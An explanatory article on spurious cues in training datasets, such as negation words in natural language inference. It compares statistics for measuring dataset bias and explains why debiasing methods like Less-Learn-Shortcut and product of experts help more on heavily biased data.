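# Why the benefit of debiasing training methods depends on how biased the training data is

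## What dataset bias is and what debiasing training tries to change

A training dataset is biased when some feature of the inputs goes together with the right answer often enough for a machine-learning model to use it, although the task is about something else. Debiasing training methods try to make the model rely less on that feature. They help a good deal on some datasets, but on others they do little or even cause harm. The amount of bias in the training data seems to be a large part of the reason.

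The best-known case comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) is true, false or undetermined given another (the premise). These labels are called entailment, contradiction and neutral. To collect training data in bulk, dataset builders showed crowd workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label. For the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock", a worker wrote the contradiction "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks". *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives this example and shows that words such as "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" are strong signs of contradiction throughout such data.

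The usual explanation, a plausible guess about the workers, is that adding "not" is the quickest way to turn a true sentence into a false one. The link between negation and contradiction also appears in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), where the word pair "nobody is" occurs only with contradiction. The habit extends beyond English and depends on who writes the sentences. In the Indonesian dataset *IndoNLI* (2021), the three words most closely tied to contradiction are all negations in text written by lay annotators, but only one of the top three is a negation in text written by experts.

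A model can therefore score well by spotting the word. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It was right on 67% of the test examples in SNLI, a large inference dataset, where always guessing the most common label gives 34%. On the more varied MultiNLI it reached about 53%, against 35% for guessing. Besides negation, it could use vague words like "animal" and "outdoors", which point to entailment, and clauses of purpose, which point to the neutral label. The worked example in SNLI's instructions to annotators had all of these features, so it may have led them to write this way. No single word that signals a label is very frequent, though.

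### The terms, on a dataset of 100 pairs

A **cue** is a feature that matches the label in the training data but does not define the task. "Not" is a cue for contradiction. Take an invented dataset of 100 sentence pairs with only two labels, 50 contradictions and 50 entailments:

| Hypothesis | Contradiction | Entailment |
|---|---|---|
| contains "not" | 27 (aligned) | 3 (conflicting) |
| does not contain "not" | 23 (neutral) | 47 (neutral) |

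In the 27 **aligned** examples the cue points to the right label. In the 3 **conflicting** examples it points to the wrong one, and the 70 **neutral** examples do not have it. (Neutral examples have nothing to do with the label called neutral in inference data. The clash of names is unfortunate, but both are standard.)

Earlier work used two categories. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) calls an example aligned if a rule that looks only at the cue gets it right, and conflicting if the rule gets it wrong. It illustrates this with a photo collection in which boats are the only objects on water. A two-way split is natural there because every photo has some background. *Rethinking Debiasing* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) added the neutral category because in much real data most examples carry no cue. In the table above, a rule that answers "contradiction" for "not"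 and "entailment" for everything else fails on the 23 contradictions without a "not". The two-way split would therefore label them conflicting, although they contain no misleading word. The absence of "not" does make entailment slightly more likely here, so whether it counts as a cue depends on where one sets the threshold.

**Plain training**, technically called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss, with every example weighted equally. The loss is a number that grows as the model's output departs from the right label. In the small dataset, the aligned pairs outnumber the conflicting ones nine to one, so a model that takes "not" as proof of contradiction lowers its average loss. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) argue in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* that when a shallow rule usually gives the right output, learning anything deeper does little to reduce the loss. Nam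 and colleagues add that a cue does damage only if it is easier to learn than the task itself.

**Debiasing training** changes the weights, the loss or the sampling of examples so that the model relies less on cues. Its **gain** is the accuracy after debiasing training minus the accuracy after plain training, on the same test set. If plain training gives 60% and debiasing training gives 64%, the gain is 4 points. If debiasing training gives 58% instead, the gain is minus 2 points. The gain depends on the test set, so the same method can have a positive gain on one set and a negative gain on another.

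### The tasks

Besides natural language inference, much of the evidence comes from four other tasks.

In question matching, the model decides whether two questions ask the same thing. *Less Learn Shortcut* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2022) studies this task on LCQMC, a Chinese corpus with about 239,000 training pairs. The Chinese word for "handy" occurs in 35 of those pairs, and 33 of them are matches, though this surely has nothing to do with the word's meaning. Du and colleagues call such a word a biased word, and any example that contains one a biased example.

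Sentiment analysis classifies a text as positive or negative. Spurious cues are harder to separate from the task here, because a word like "awful" is evidence of a negative label. Du and colleagues hold that no single word should reveal the label on its own, so they count every link between a single word and a label as spurious. Readers who find this too strict for sentiment will also interpret a count of biased words in sentiment data differently.

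In extractive question answering, the model reads a question and a passage and marks where in the passage the answer starts and ends. There is no fixed list of labels for a word to correlate with, so the cues differ from those in classification. *Improving QA Generalization by Concurrent Modeling of Multiple Biases* (Wu, Moosavi and colleagues, 2020) describes several. The question word alone may be enough ("when" calls for a date, and the passage may have only one). The answer may be in the sentence that most resembles the question. Sometimes the model can ignore the question because the answer is the most prominent name in the passage. To find biased examples, Wu and colleagues train a **bias model**, which can use only the cue, and count the examples it answers correctly.

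In image classification, researchers often plant the cue themselves, which lets them choose how many examples carry it. In Colored MNIST, each handwritten digit mostly appears in its own colour. In Corrupted CIFAR-10, each type of object mostly appears with its own type of image corruption, such as noise or blur. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset by combining two photo collections. Its waterbirds mostly appear in front of water and its landbirds in front of land; only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

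### Why the ordinary test score hides a cue

Researchers normally test a model on held-out examples from the same source as the training data. The same people wrote those examples with the same habits, so they contain the same cues. Suppose two models are tested on 100 new pairs with the same make-up as the table above. Model A compares the sentences properly and is right nine times in ten, whether or not there is a "not". Model B is just as good on pairs without "not", but answers "contradiction" whenever the word appears. Model A gets 90 pairs right. Model B gets 63 of the 70 pairs without "not" and 27 of the 30 pairs with it, so its in-domain score is also 90. On a test set made up only of conflicting pairs, model A would still get about 90% right and model B would get none right.

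Real models show signs of being more like B. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into an easy part, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and a hard part, which it got wrong. The best of three then-strong inference models scored 86.5% on the whole set, with 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. The gap suggests that the model used cues but doesn't prove it, because some pairs in the hard part may be difficult for other reasons.

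An adversarial test set gives a more direct check. Its makers write or select examples in which the cue stops working, so a model that relies on the cue must fail on a known portion of them. DuQM is a test set of this kind for question matching, and SENTI_robust is one for sentiment analysis. Another option is **worst-group accuracy**. Sagawa and colleagues group the examples by each combination of label and cue, and report the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. The small dataset has four such groups, and model B does worst on entailments with a "not", at 0%. These groups can be very small. In the MultiNLI training split that Sagawa and colleagues use, entailments with a negation word make up 1,521 of 206,175 examples.

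Neither check reveals much about cues that nobody has thought of. Partly for that reason, Wu and colleagues also test their question-answering models on six ordinary datasets from other domains, where the old cues may be weaker or different.

### HANS

The most common adversarial set for inference is HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), by McCoy and colleagues. It targets word overlap, the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. For example, the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" contains all the content words of the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge" and entails it. Swapping the two people in the premise gives "The actor was paid by the judge", which has the same overlap but no longer entails the hypothesis.

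McCoy and colleagues had reason to expect that models would rely on this cue. In the MultiNLI training data, they counted 2,158 examples with full overlap that are labeled entailment and 261 that are not. Those 261 are weaker evidence against the cue than their number suggests, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not (for example, "I don't care" and "I care"). A model could handle those 133 by learning a second shortcut about negation while keeping the first.

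HANS tests three versions of the cue, each a special case of the one before:

- the hypothesis uses only words from the premise, in any order;
- the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise;
- the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as "the artist slept" in "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

Each version has five sentence templates where the cue gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. With 1,000 examples per template, that makes 10,000 per version and 30,000 in all. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because McCoy and colleagues found the distinction between contradiction and neutral too unclear for many of their sentences. When a model trained on three labels outputs contradiction or neutral, the answer is counted as non-entailment.

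Chance level is thus 50%. A model that answers "entailment" to everything also scores exactly 50%, since it gets one half of the set right and the other half wrong. So a score near 50% on HANS doesn't necessarily mean that a model is guessing. The four models that McCoy and colleagues tested were not guessing, since they were almost always right on the entailment half and scored below 10% on most of the other half. To tell whether a model is guessing, one has to look at the two halves separately.

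HANS also tests only one cue, word overlap. It does not directly test whether a model relies on the word "not", so a method that targets single-word cues can raise a HANS score only indirectly. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, point out that HANS covers only high overlap, although very low overlap can also mislead a model into predicting non-entailment.

### What the methods do

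Deleting the aligned examples can create a new bias, as Gururangan and colleagues explain. If all contradictions with "no" are removed, "no" remains mostly in the other two classes and becomes a cue against contradiction. In the dataset of 100 pairs, deleting the 27 aligned examples would leave "not" in three pairs, all entailments. Deletion also removes useful information, such as that a dog is an animal. Most debiasing methods therefore keep the examples and change how much each one counts.

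Down-weighting is the most literal way to do this. Du and colleagues count how often each word appears with each label, then reduce the contribution to the loss of examples containing words strongly tied to a label. Wu and colleagues also down-weight examples for question answering, but get the weights from bias models instead of word counts.

Other methods combine the main model with a bias model during training. In product of experts, the version that Rajaee and colleagues test, the bias model is a small, weak model whose probabilities are multiplied by the main model's to produce a joint prediction. When the weak model already gives the correct answer a high probability, the joint prediction is good and the main model has little left to learn, so it learns mostly from the examples where the weak model doesn't help. After training, the main model is used alone.

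Nam and colleagues train two networks side by side. They push the first towards whatever is easy to learn, which they expect to be the cue, and train the second with extra weight on the examples on which the first does badly. Rajaee and colleagues describe a related method that trains a model again on the examples it never learned, or learned and then forgot. Nobody has to name the cue in advance, which is a practical advantage, but the method assumes that the first model's errors are mostly examples that conflict with the cue.

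Balancing known groups does not rely on that assumption. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), a method from Sagawa and colleagues, minimises the loss of whichever combination of label and cue currently has the highest loss, so three entailment examples with a "not" can matter as much as 47 without one. Someone must first identify the cue and mark whether it appears in each training example.

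If the same 100 pairs contained "not" once instead of 30 times, 99 of them would be neutral, but the methods would still have to raise or lower the weight of some examples. With so few cues in the dataset, the methods may have little or nothing to correct. Kuang and colleagues note that people who train models usually do not know beforehand how biased their data are, or whether they are biased at all.

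## How the amount of bias in a dataset is measured

Researchers commonly use four methods to measure how biased a dataset is. They count how often words occur with each label, test whether those counts could be due to chance, train a model that can use only the cue, or compare the distribution of labels with and without the cue. These methods can give very different results on the same data. The invented dataset of 100 sentence pairs, where "not" occurs in 27 contradictions and 3 entailments, is small enough to work out most of these measurements by hand.

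### Word counts

Du and colleagues use the simplest statistic, which they call the **biased degree** of a word for a label:

biased degree = (examples with the word and the label) / (examples with the word)

In LCQMC, 33 of the 35 question pairs containing "handy" are matches, so the word's biased degree for "match" is 0.94. For question matching, Du and colleagues call a word biased if it occurs in at least 3 examples and has a biased degree of at least 0.8 for some label. "Handy" meets both conditions. So does the word for "float", which occurs in only 5 pairs, all of them non-matches. Its biased degree is 1.00, higher than that of "handy", although 5 pairs are much weaker evidence than 35.

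Du and colleagues describe a whole dataset by its share of biased examples (41% of the training pairs in LCQMC). This share depends on text length. Suppose each word in a text has a 4% chance of being a biased word. A 12-word text, about the length of a pair in LCQMC, then has a 39% chance of containing at least one, and a 100-word text has a 98% chance. A collection of long reviews can therefore look far more biased than a collection of short questions, even if its individual words are no more one-sided.

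A fixed threshold of 0.8 also does not account for how common each label is. If 85% of the examples in a dataset have the same label, a typical word with no connection to the label will have a biased degree of about 0.85 and count as biased.

### Allowing for chance

A rare word can reach a biased degree of 0.8 by chance. If a word unrelated to the labels occurs in three examples of a dataset with two equally common labels, the probability that all three have the first label is 1/8, and the probability that all three have the second is also 1/8. So 25% of such words would have a biased degree of 1. The share of words that reach 0.8 doesn't fall steadily as words become more common. It is 12.5% for words with four occurrences but 37.5% for words with five, because four out of five is 0.8. It is 11% at ten occurrences and about 0.05% at 35.

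Chance alone can't explain the biased words in LCQMC, though. Matches are the more common label (58% of the training pairs), so chance should produce more words biased towards "match". But Du and colleagues found 11,145 words biased towards non-matches and 4,721 towards matches, possibly because the two questions in a non-matching pair share fewer words, so these pairs contain more distinct words.

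The calculation also assumes that a word's occurrences are independent, which is often untrue in inference data. Each premise comes with one hypothesis per label, so a rare word that occurs in just one premise normally appears once under each label.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, replace the two thresholds with a single significance test. Let n be the number of times a word occurs, p̂ the share of those occurrences that have a given label, and p₀ the share one would expect if the word carried no information. Then

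z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

The denominator is the typical size of a chance fluctuation in p̂, and z is the distance between the observed and the expected share, counted in such fluctuations. With p₀ = 0.5, the two cases work out as follows:

- 33 of 35: z = (0.943 − 0.5) / 0.0845 = 5.24
- 3 of 3: z = (1 − 0.5) / 0.289 = 1.73

The formula relies on the normal approximation, which is accurate only when n is large. With three occurrences, a z of 1.73 corresponds to a probability of about 4%, but the exact probability of 3 out of 3 is 12.5%.

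At the usual 1% significance level, z must exceed 2.33. But if all 28,000 words in SNLI are tested at that level, about 280 harmless words will exceed the threshold by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 1% by the number of tests. This raises the threshold to about 4.96, which "handy" still exceeds.

But that result depends on p₀. Gardner and colleagues set it to 1 divided by the number of labels, because they take the same strict view of single words as Du and colleagues. If p₀ is instead the actual share of matches in LCQMC, 0.58, the z of "handy" falls to 4.35 and the word no longer passes the test. *CKBP v2* (2023), which presents an evaluation set for commonsense knowledge, uses the actual share of each label and leaves out words that occur fewer than 20 times. It reports 83 suspicious words in a vocabulary of 3,852.

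The test is strict for rare words. When all n occurrences of a word have the same label and p₀ is 0.5, z equals √n, so the word needs at least 25 occurrences to pass the corrected threshold. Some real cues are surely rarer than that. But very common words can pass with tiny deviations from p₀. A word that occurs 10,000 times needs just 52.5% of its occurrences to have the same label.

Gardner and colleagues explain such deviations with a simple model in which a worker draws examples from an unbiased pool. The worker rejects a fraction r of those that combine a certain word with the "wrong" label, and draws again. Among examples with the word, the worker keeps 1 − r with the wrong label for every one with the right label, so the right label's share is 1/(2 − r). A share of 33/35 would correspond to an r of about 0.94.

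This share doesn't depend on how many examples the worker writes, but z grows with the square root of the number of examples, so a larger dataset will have more significant words even if the workers' habits are identical. When Gardner and colleagues ran the test on a random 24% of the SNLI training set, they found far fewer significant words than in the full set. The number of significant words is therefore a poor basis for comparing datasets of different sizes.

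Even a deviation of a few points can apparently affect a model's predictions. Gardner and colleagues trained ALBERT, a pretrained language model, on SNLI. For each label, they took the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest, and gave the model each word on its own. Compared with the low-z words, the high-z words raised the predicted probability of their label by an average of 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. In a similar test on RTE, an inference dataset about a hundredth the size of SNLI, the difference for entailment was only 2.2 points. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that single words are very unnatural inputs, so the effect in full sentences may be different. Still, many of the high-z words are ordinary, such as "for", "to" and "near", and a list of the most one-sided words would leave them out.

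### How much a cue is worth

*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) uses two statistics that come closer than a biased degree or a z-value to showing how many correct answers a model could get by following a cue. The paper studies a task called ARCT, in which a model reads a reason and a claim and picks which of two warrants, or unstated assumptions, connects them. If the reason is that it is raining and the claim is that you should take an umbrella, the right warrant might be "it is bad to get wet" and the wrong one "it is good to get wet".

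A cue applies to a question if it occurs in one warrant but not in the other. Its **coverage** is the share of questions to which it applies. Its **productivity** is the share of those questions in which the warrant with the cue is correct. A cue is useful if its productivity is above 1/m, where m is the number of options.

In ARCT, "not" has a coverage of 0.64 and a productivity of 0.61. A model that picks the warrant with "not" when the cue applies and guesses otherwise would be right on 0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 57% of the questions. But the cue is much weaker in the test set than in the training set (a productivity of 0.52 against 0.65), so the same rule would be right on less than 52% of the test questions.

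Niven and Kao also trained BERT, another pretrained language model, on the warrants alone. Its best run scored 71% on the test set and its median run scored 67.5%, so BERT must have used much more than the word "not". Statistics for single words miss cues that depend on combinations of words, and adding up the statistics for many words would count a question more than once if it contained several of them.

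COPA is a similar task, in which the model picks the more plausible of two causes or effects. *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* (2019) reports that the word with the highest coverage in COPA is "a", at 21.2%. Its productivity is 57.5%, so relying on it would raise accuracy only 1.6 percentage points above guessing.

*Trawling for Trolling* (2020), which presents a dataset of online trolling, multiplies the two numbers and calls the product the strength of the cue. This measure is questionable because it can rank a useless cue above a useful one. On a two-option task, a word that applies to every question and is right half the time is useless, but its strength is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, which is higher than the 0.39 for "not" in ARCT. The strongest cues in the trolling data also tend to be rare. Most occur in fewer than ten examples of one class, so their measured strength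 may well be due to chance.

Huang and Zhu (2021), in *Statistically Profiling Biases in Natural Language Reasoning Datasets and Models*, look beyond single words. They also consider typos, tense, negation, sentiment, named entities and word overlap. For each feature that occurs at least five times, they take the examples that have it and measure how uneven the labels are:

cue score = (mean squared deviation of the labels from an even split) / exp(divergence between the training and test labels)

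Their definition uses label counts, but they report the scores as percentages, which fits label shares better. With shares, the word "not" in the 100 pairs would have a numerator of (0.9 − 0.5)² = 0.16. The denominator uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence to lower the score of a feature whose labels are distributed differently in the training and test sets. This divergence is at most 0.69 with natural logarithms, so a complete mismatch only halves the score. A cue that goes with the opposite label in the test set could therefore still rank fairly high.

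The method finds some familiar cues. The top five in MultiNLI are "never", "no", "nothing", "any" and "anything". The method is less informative for SWAG, a dataset of sentence endings. SWAG's five highest scores add up to 31%, against 53% for SNLI, which would suggest that SWAG is moderately biased. Yet when Huang and Zhu trained RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on SWAG, it picked the right one of four endings 58% of the time without seeing the beginning. They explain that SWAG has more cues than the other nine datasets they tested combined, so the top five leave out most of its bias.

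### What a cue-only model gets right

Bias-model accuracy, the share of examples that a bias model gets right, avoids this problem because it doesn't require a list of cues. Gururangan and colleagues' hypothesis-only classifier is one such model. In the 100 pairs, the best rule based only on "not" predicts "contradiction" when the word is present and "entailment" when it is absent, and is right on 27 + 47 = 74 pairs.

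For question answering, Wu and colleagues use four bias models. Three correspond to the cues described earlier: the question word, the sentence most similar to the question, and the passage without the question. The fourth is a small, shallow network that receives the full input but can learn only simple patterns. To keep the models from memorising the answers, they split the biased examples into two halves, train a separate model on each, and score each half with the model trained on the other.

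A bias model's accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline. On a task with two equally common labels, guessing gets 50% right. When the task is to mark the exact start and end of an answer in a long passage, guessing gets almost nothing right, so 50% accuracy would indicate a strong bias. Accuracy also depends on how difficult the examples are, so Wu and colleagues divide the bias model's accuracy by that of a full model trained on the same data. If the bias model gets 30% right and the full model 60%, the ratio is 0.5. A ratio of 1 would mean that the cue alone is enough to match the full model.

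The choice of bias model also affects the measured bias. Huang and Zhu trained four models on complete pairs, then tested them on the SNLI test set with the premises removed. Accuracy ranged from 45% for RoBERTa to 60% for fastText, a simple word-based classifier. Gururangan and colleagues' classifier, which was trained without premises, reached 67%. A model that has learned to use the premise will do worse when the premise is missing, so part of the difference comes from the models rather than from SNLI.

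With several bias models, the measured amount of bias also depends on how one combines their results. In the question-answering dataset SQuAD, at least one of Wu and colleagues' four models is right on 62% of the examples, but all four are right on only 3%. A correct answer also does not prove that an example is biased, because the shallow network may have answered an easy question without relying on bias, and any model will sometimes be right by chance.

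### Bias magnitude and bias prevalence

Kuang and colleagues separate how strong a cue is from how many examples have it. They define **bias magnitude** as the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the overall distribution of labels and the distribution among examples with the cue. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero if they are the same:

bias magnitude = sum over all labels of P(label) × ln( P(label) / P(label given the cue) )

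Across the 100 pairs, contradiction and entailment each have a probability of 0.5. Among pairs with "not", the probability of contradiction is 0.9 and that of entailment is 0.1. The magnitude is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51.

**Bias prevalence** is the share of examples that carry a cue whose magnitude exceeds a chosen threshold. In the 100 pairs, the other possible cue, the absence of "not", has a magnitude of 0.06. Prevalence is therefore 0.30 at a threshold of 0.1, where only the 30 pairs with "not" count, and 1 at a threshold of 0.05, where all 100 count. With two equally common labels, a magnitude of 0.1 corresponds to a biased degree of about 0.71. This is looser than Du and colleagues' threshold, a biased degree of 0.8, which corresponds to a magnitude of 0.22.

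Kuang and colleagues chose KL divergence because earlier measures can mislead when some labels are much more common than others. The biased degree, which is the probability of a label given the cue, can be high merely because the label is common. Nam and colleagues used entropy, which measures how unpredictable the label is once the cue is known. Suppose 90% of all examples are positive, but only 10% of those with the cue are. The label is equally predictable in both groups, so the entropy is the same even though the cue reverses the label distribution. The KL divergence between the two distributions is 1.76, which reflects this change.

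Magnitude has its own weakness with rare words. If a label never occurs with the cue, the formula divides by zero and the magnitude is infinite. "Float", with 5 non-matches out of 5, would count as infinitely biased. The formula doesn't account for chance, so using it on text would require a minimum count or some smoothing.

Kuang and colleagues used these two statistics to compare the usual benchmarks with datasets that have naturally occurring bias. COCO is a large set of internet photos in which skateboards tend to appear with men. COMPAS contains scores from a commercial algorithm that estimates how likely offenders are to reoffend, and its risk levels are linked to race. At a threshold of 0.1, bias prevalence is 0.08 in COCO and 0.15 in COMPAS, compared with 1 in the benchmarks.

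Mathematically, prevalence should be low when a cue is rare. In the 100 pairs, "not" raises the share of contradictions by 40 points, from 50% to 90%. The overall share is 50%, so the share among pairs without "not" must be 0.30/0.70 × 40 = 17 points below that. If "not" occurred in only 3% of the pairs, the share among the rest would be just over 1 point below 50%, and nearly all pairs would be neutral.

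Kuang and colleagues prove a more general version for a cue with two values and a task with two labels. For both values to be very strong cues, the cue must be about as common as the label it goes with, but this is not enough if the label is rare. Suppose a label and its cue each occur in 5% of examples, and 90.5% of the examples with the cue have the label. The cue then has a magnitude of about 2.04, but its absence has a magnitude of only 0.07, so prevalence at a threshold of 0.1 is 0.05. Colored MNIST meets these conditions by design, since its ten digits are about equally common and each has its own colour, but data that nobody designed would often not meet them.

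The argument is convincing for a single cue, but the figures for COCO and COMPAS don't measure the total bias in those datasets, because each covers only one pair of attributes that earlier researchers had already singled out. Text can contain thousands of rare cues, which together may appear in a large share of the examples. Prevalence also isn't low in all real data. Kuang and colleagues note that in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos, the link between heavy makeup and gender produces much the same pattern as in the benchmarks.

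### Conflicting examples in image data

Studies of image classification usually report the share of conflicting examples, so a lower number means more bias. Common settings for Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10 are 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5%.

The share of conflicting examples in unbiased data depends on the number of classes. If colour gives no information about the digit, images of each colour are spread evenly over the ten digits, only one of which matches the colour, so 10% of the images are aligned and 90% are conflicting. In general, the conflicting share in unbiased data with k equally common classes is 1 − 1/k. A dataset with 50% conflicting examples is therefore unbiased if it has two classes, but with ten classes it has five times as many aligned images as expected by chance. In the ten-class case, the bias magnitude of each colour is 0.37.

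These figures assume that every image has a cue. If some examples are neutral, the share of conflicting examples can be low because the cue is rare. The share is 3% in the 100 pairs, which would indicate severe bias in Colored MNIST. If "not" occurred in only two pairs, one with each label, the share would fall to 1%, even though the word would carry no information about the label.

### One dataset, seven numbers

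The table gives the values for the 100 pairs, and what they would be if "not" still occurred in 30 pairs but had no link to the label.

| Statistic | 100 pairs | No link | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased degree of "not" | 0.90 | 0.50 | chance, and how common each label is |
| z-statistic of "not" | 4.38 | 0 | real cues that are rare |
| Coverage and productivity | 0.30 and 0.90 | 0.30 and 0.50 | cues made of several words |
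| Bias-model accuracy | 74% | 50% | which cue the model uses |
| Bias magnitude of "not" | 0.51 | 0 | chance, and how many examples have the cue |
| Bias prevalence (threshold 0.1) | 0.30 | 0 | how far a cue is above or below the threshold |
| Conflicting examples | 3% | 15% | whether the cue is strong or just rare |

There is no general way to convert one of these values into another. Some describe a single word, others a whole dataset. Most rise with more bias, but the share of conflicting examples falls. Their values when there is no bias also differ, and can depend on the number of labels, how common each label is, or how often the cue occurs. A biased share of 30% may therefore reflect different amounts of bias in two studies.

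Different measures can lead to different conclusions about whether a dataset is biased. Using word counts, Du and colleagues found that only 0.25% of the training examples in MultiNLI are biased. But Gururangan and colleagues' hypothesis-only classifier was about 18 percentage points more accurate than guessing on the same dataset. The difference could come from many words that are each too weakly associated with a label to pass Du and colleagues' threshold, but that together help predict it.

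Models do not always use the strong cues in a dataset. Huang and Zhu compared each model's accuracy on test examples with and without a given cue. In RACE, a dataset of English exam questions, "above" has the highest cue score, at nearly 14%. FastText was 9 points more accurate on examples with the word, which suggests that it used the cue. ESIM, an older neural inference model, was 8 points less accurate on them, and BERT and RoBERTa were also slightly less accurate.

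## How debiasing changes training on heavily and lightly biased data

A model trained without debiasing follows a cue where the cue predicts the label better than anything else the model has learned. Debiasing can only correct predictions that the cue has changed, so its gain should be large when the cue is strong and close to zero when it is weak. A calculation with two features shows this precisely.

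### One cue and one real feature

Suppose a task has two equally common labels. The cue points to the right label with probability p, and a feature that belongs to the task (the real feature) does so with probability q = 0.9. The two are independent given the label, so the real feature is right just as often when the cue is wrong as when it is right. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) defines dataset bias with the same independence assumption, and adds that only the cue's relation to the label changes at test time.

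The odds from independent features multiply, so when the real feature and the cue point to different labels, the best predictor follows the one with the higher odds. The real feature favours its label by 9 to 1 and the cue favours its label by p to 1 − p, so the best predictor follows the cue if p is above 0.9 and the real feature if p is below 0.9.

At p = 0.95, the cue's odds are 19 to 1, so the model always follows the cue and gets 0% of conflicting examples right. At p = 0.6, the cue's odds are only 1.5 to 1, so the model always follows the real feature and gets 90% of them right. A model that cannot use the cue gets 90% right in both cases, so removing the cue raises accuracy on conflicting examples by 90 points at p = 0.95 and does not change it at p = 0.6.

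The same calculation gives the gain on three kinds of test set:

| Test set | Gain at p = 0.6 | Gain at p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting examples only | 0 | +90 |
| Cue points to a random label | 0 | +40 |
| Same make-up as the training data | 0 | −5 |

The loss of 5 points in the last row is unavoidable, because the cue really does help on data of that kind.

Even at p = 0.6, the cue changes the best predictor's confidence, though not its answer. The predictor assigns its answer a probability of 93% when the cue agrees with the real feature and 86% when it disagrees. A word can therefore shift a model's probabilities, as Gardner and colleagues found for many ordinary words, without reducing its accuracy.

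### Why real gains are more gradual

In real data, the evidence for the right answer is clear in some examples and faint in others. Suppose the real feature's reliability is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 across examples, and the model is given that reliability for each example. The model then follows the cue only where the real feature is less reliable than p, the cue's reliability. Accuracy on conflicting examples is 1 − p² with the cue and 75% without it, so removing the cue raises accuracy by p² − 0.25. This gain rises smoothly with p, from 11 points at p = 0.6 to 39 points at p = 0.8 and 65 points at p = 0.95.

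Weak cues can also combine to outweigh a real feature. A cue with p = 0.8 has odds of 4 to 1, which is weaker than a real feature with odds of 9 to 1, but two such cues that point to the same label have combined odds of 16 to 1. A dataset with many weak cues may therefore do more damage than its strongest single word would suggest.

The calculation also assumes that the model has learned both features perfectly. With finite data and training time, the easier feature has an advantage. Nam and colleagues show this on a version of Colored MNIST in which 99% of the images are aligned. A network trained to recognise the digit was right on 50% of an unbiased test set, compared with 96% after training on unbiased data. When they trained the network to recognise the colour instead, its accuracy stayed at practically 100%, although the digit was an equally reliable cue. *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini,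 Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier work in which networks relied only on the simplest feature even though a more complex one was more predictive. A model can therefore favour an easier cue even when p is below q.

Pretrained models can be more robust than the calculation predicts. He et al. added a word naming a label to the start of every SNLI hypothesis. At a "cheating rate" of 0.9, the word named the right label in 90% of the training examples and a random one in the rest, so it was right about 93% of the time. BERT reaches about 91% on SNLI without the added word. Under the two-feature rule, a model trained without debiasing should therefore follow the word, and its accuracy should drop to chance (33%) on a test set where the word is random. Accuracy fell by only about 20 points at that cheating rate, and it hardly changed at rates up to about 0.6.

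### Less-Learn-Shortcut

Du and colleagues call their method Less-Learn-Shortcut (LLS). It gives each biased word a score:

word score = highest biased degree for any label + α × number of examples with the word

Here α sets how much the word's frequency matters. An example's score, s, is the average over its biased words. (If word overlap points to a different label from the biased words, LLS uses the lowest word score instead.) The weight of the example in the loss is then

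weight = 1 − β × (s − lowest s) / (highest s − lowest s)

where β sets how far a weight can fall. Examples without a biased word keep a weight of 1.

With α = 0, β = 0.5 and scores from 0.8 to 1, a question pair whose only biased word is "handy", with a biased degree of 0.94, gets a weight of 0.64. A pair with "float" gets 0.5, even though the bias of "float" is estimated from only five examples. A positive α counteracts this by raising the scores of frequent words.

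The weight depends on the words in an example, not its label. Each of the 2 non-matches with "handy" loses as much weight as each of the 33 matches, provided none of them contains another biased word. All 35 pairs count for less, but "handy" still goes with a match in 94% of them. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, such weights wouldn't change the best predictor. LLS presumably works by making the model learn these words more slowly while it learns other things.

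On lightly biased data, LLS has few examples to down-weight. Only 0.25% of MNLI's training examples are biased and the rest keep a weight of 1, so the total weight would hardly change even if LLS ignored every biased example. Models train on small batches, and about 85% of randomly drawn batches of 64 MNLI examples would contain no biased example. A batch of that size from LCQMC contains 26 on average. Training on MNLI with LLS is therefore nearly the same as plain training, and the measured gains were below half a point. Du and colleagues conclude that LLS is not applicable to relatively unbiased data such as MNLI.

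### Product of experts

A bias model allows a correction that takes the label into account. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) uses a simple version as a baseline, weighting each example by 1 minus the probability that the bias model gives to the right label. In the dataset of 100 sentence pairs, a bias model whose only input is whether "not" is present gives contradiction a probability of 0.9 when "not" is present. The 27 aligned pairs get a weight of 0.1 each and the 3 conflicting pairs get 0.9 each. Both groups then have a total weight of 2.7, so "not" no longer favours either label.

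*End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) uses a steeper version called debiased focal loss. It squares the same weight, so an aligned pair would get 0.01 and a conflicting pair 0.81.

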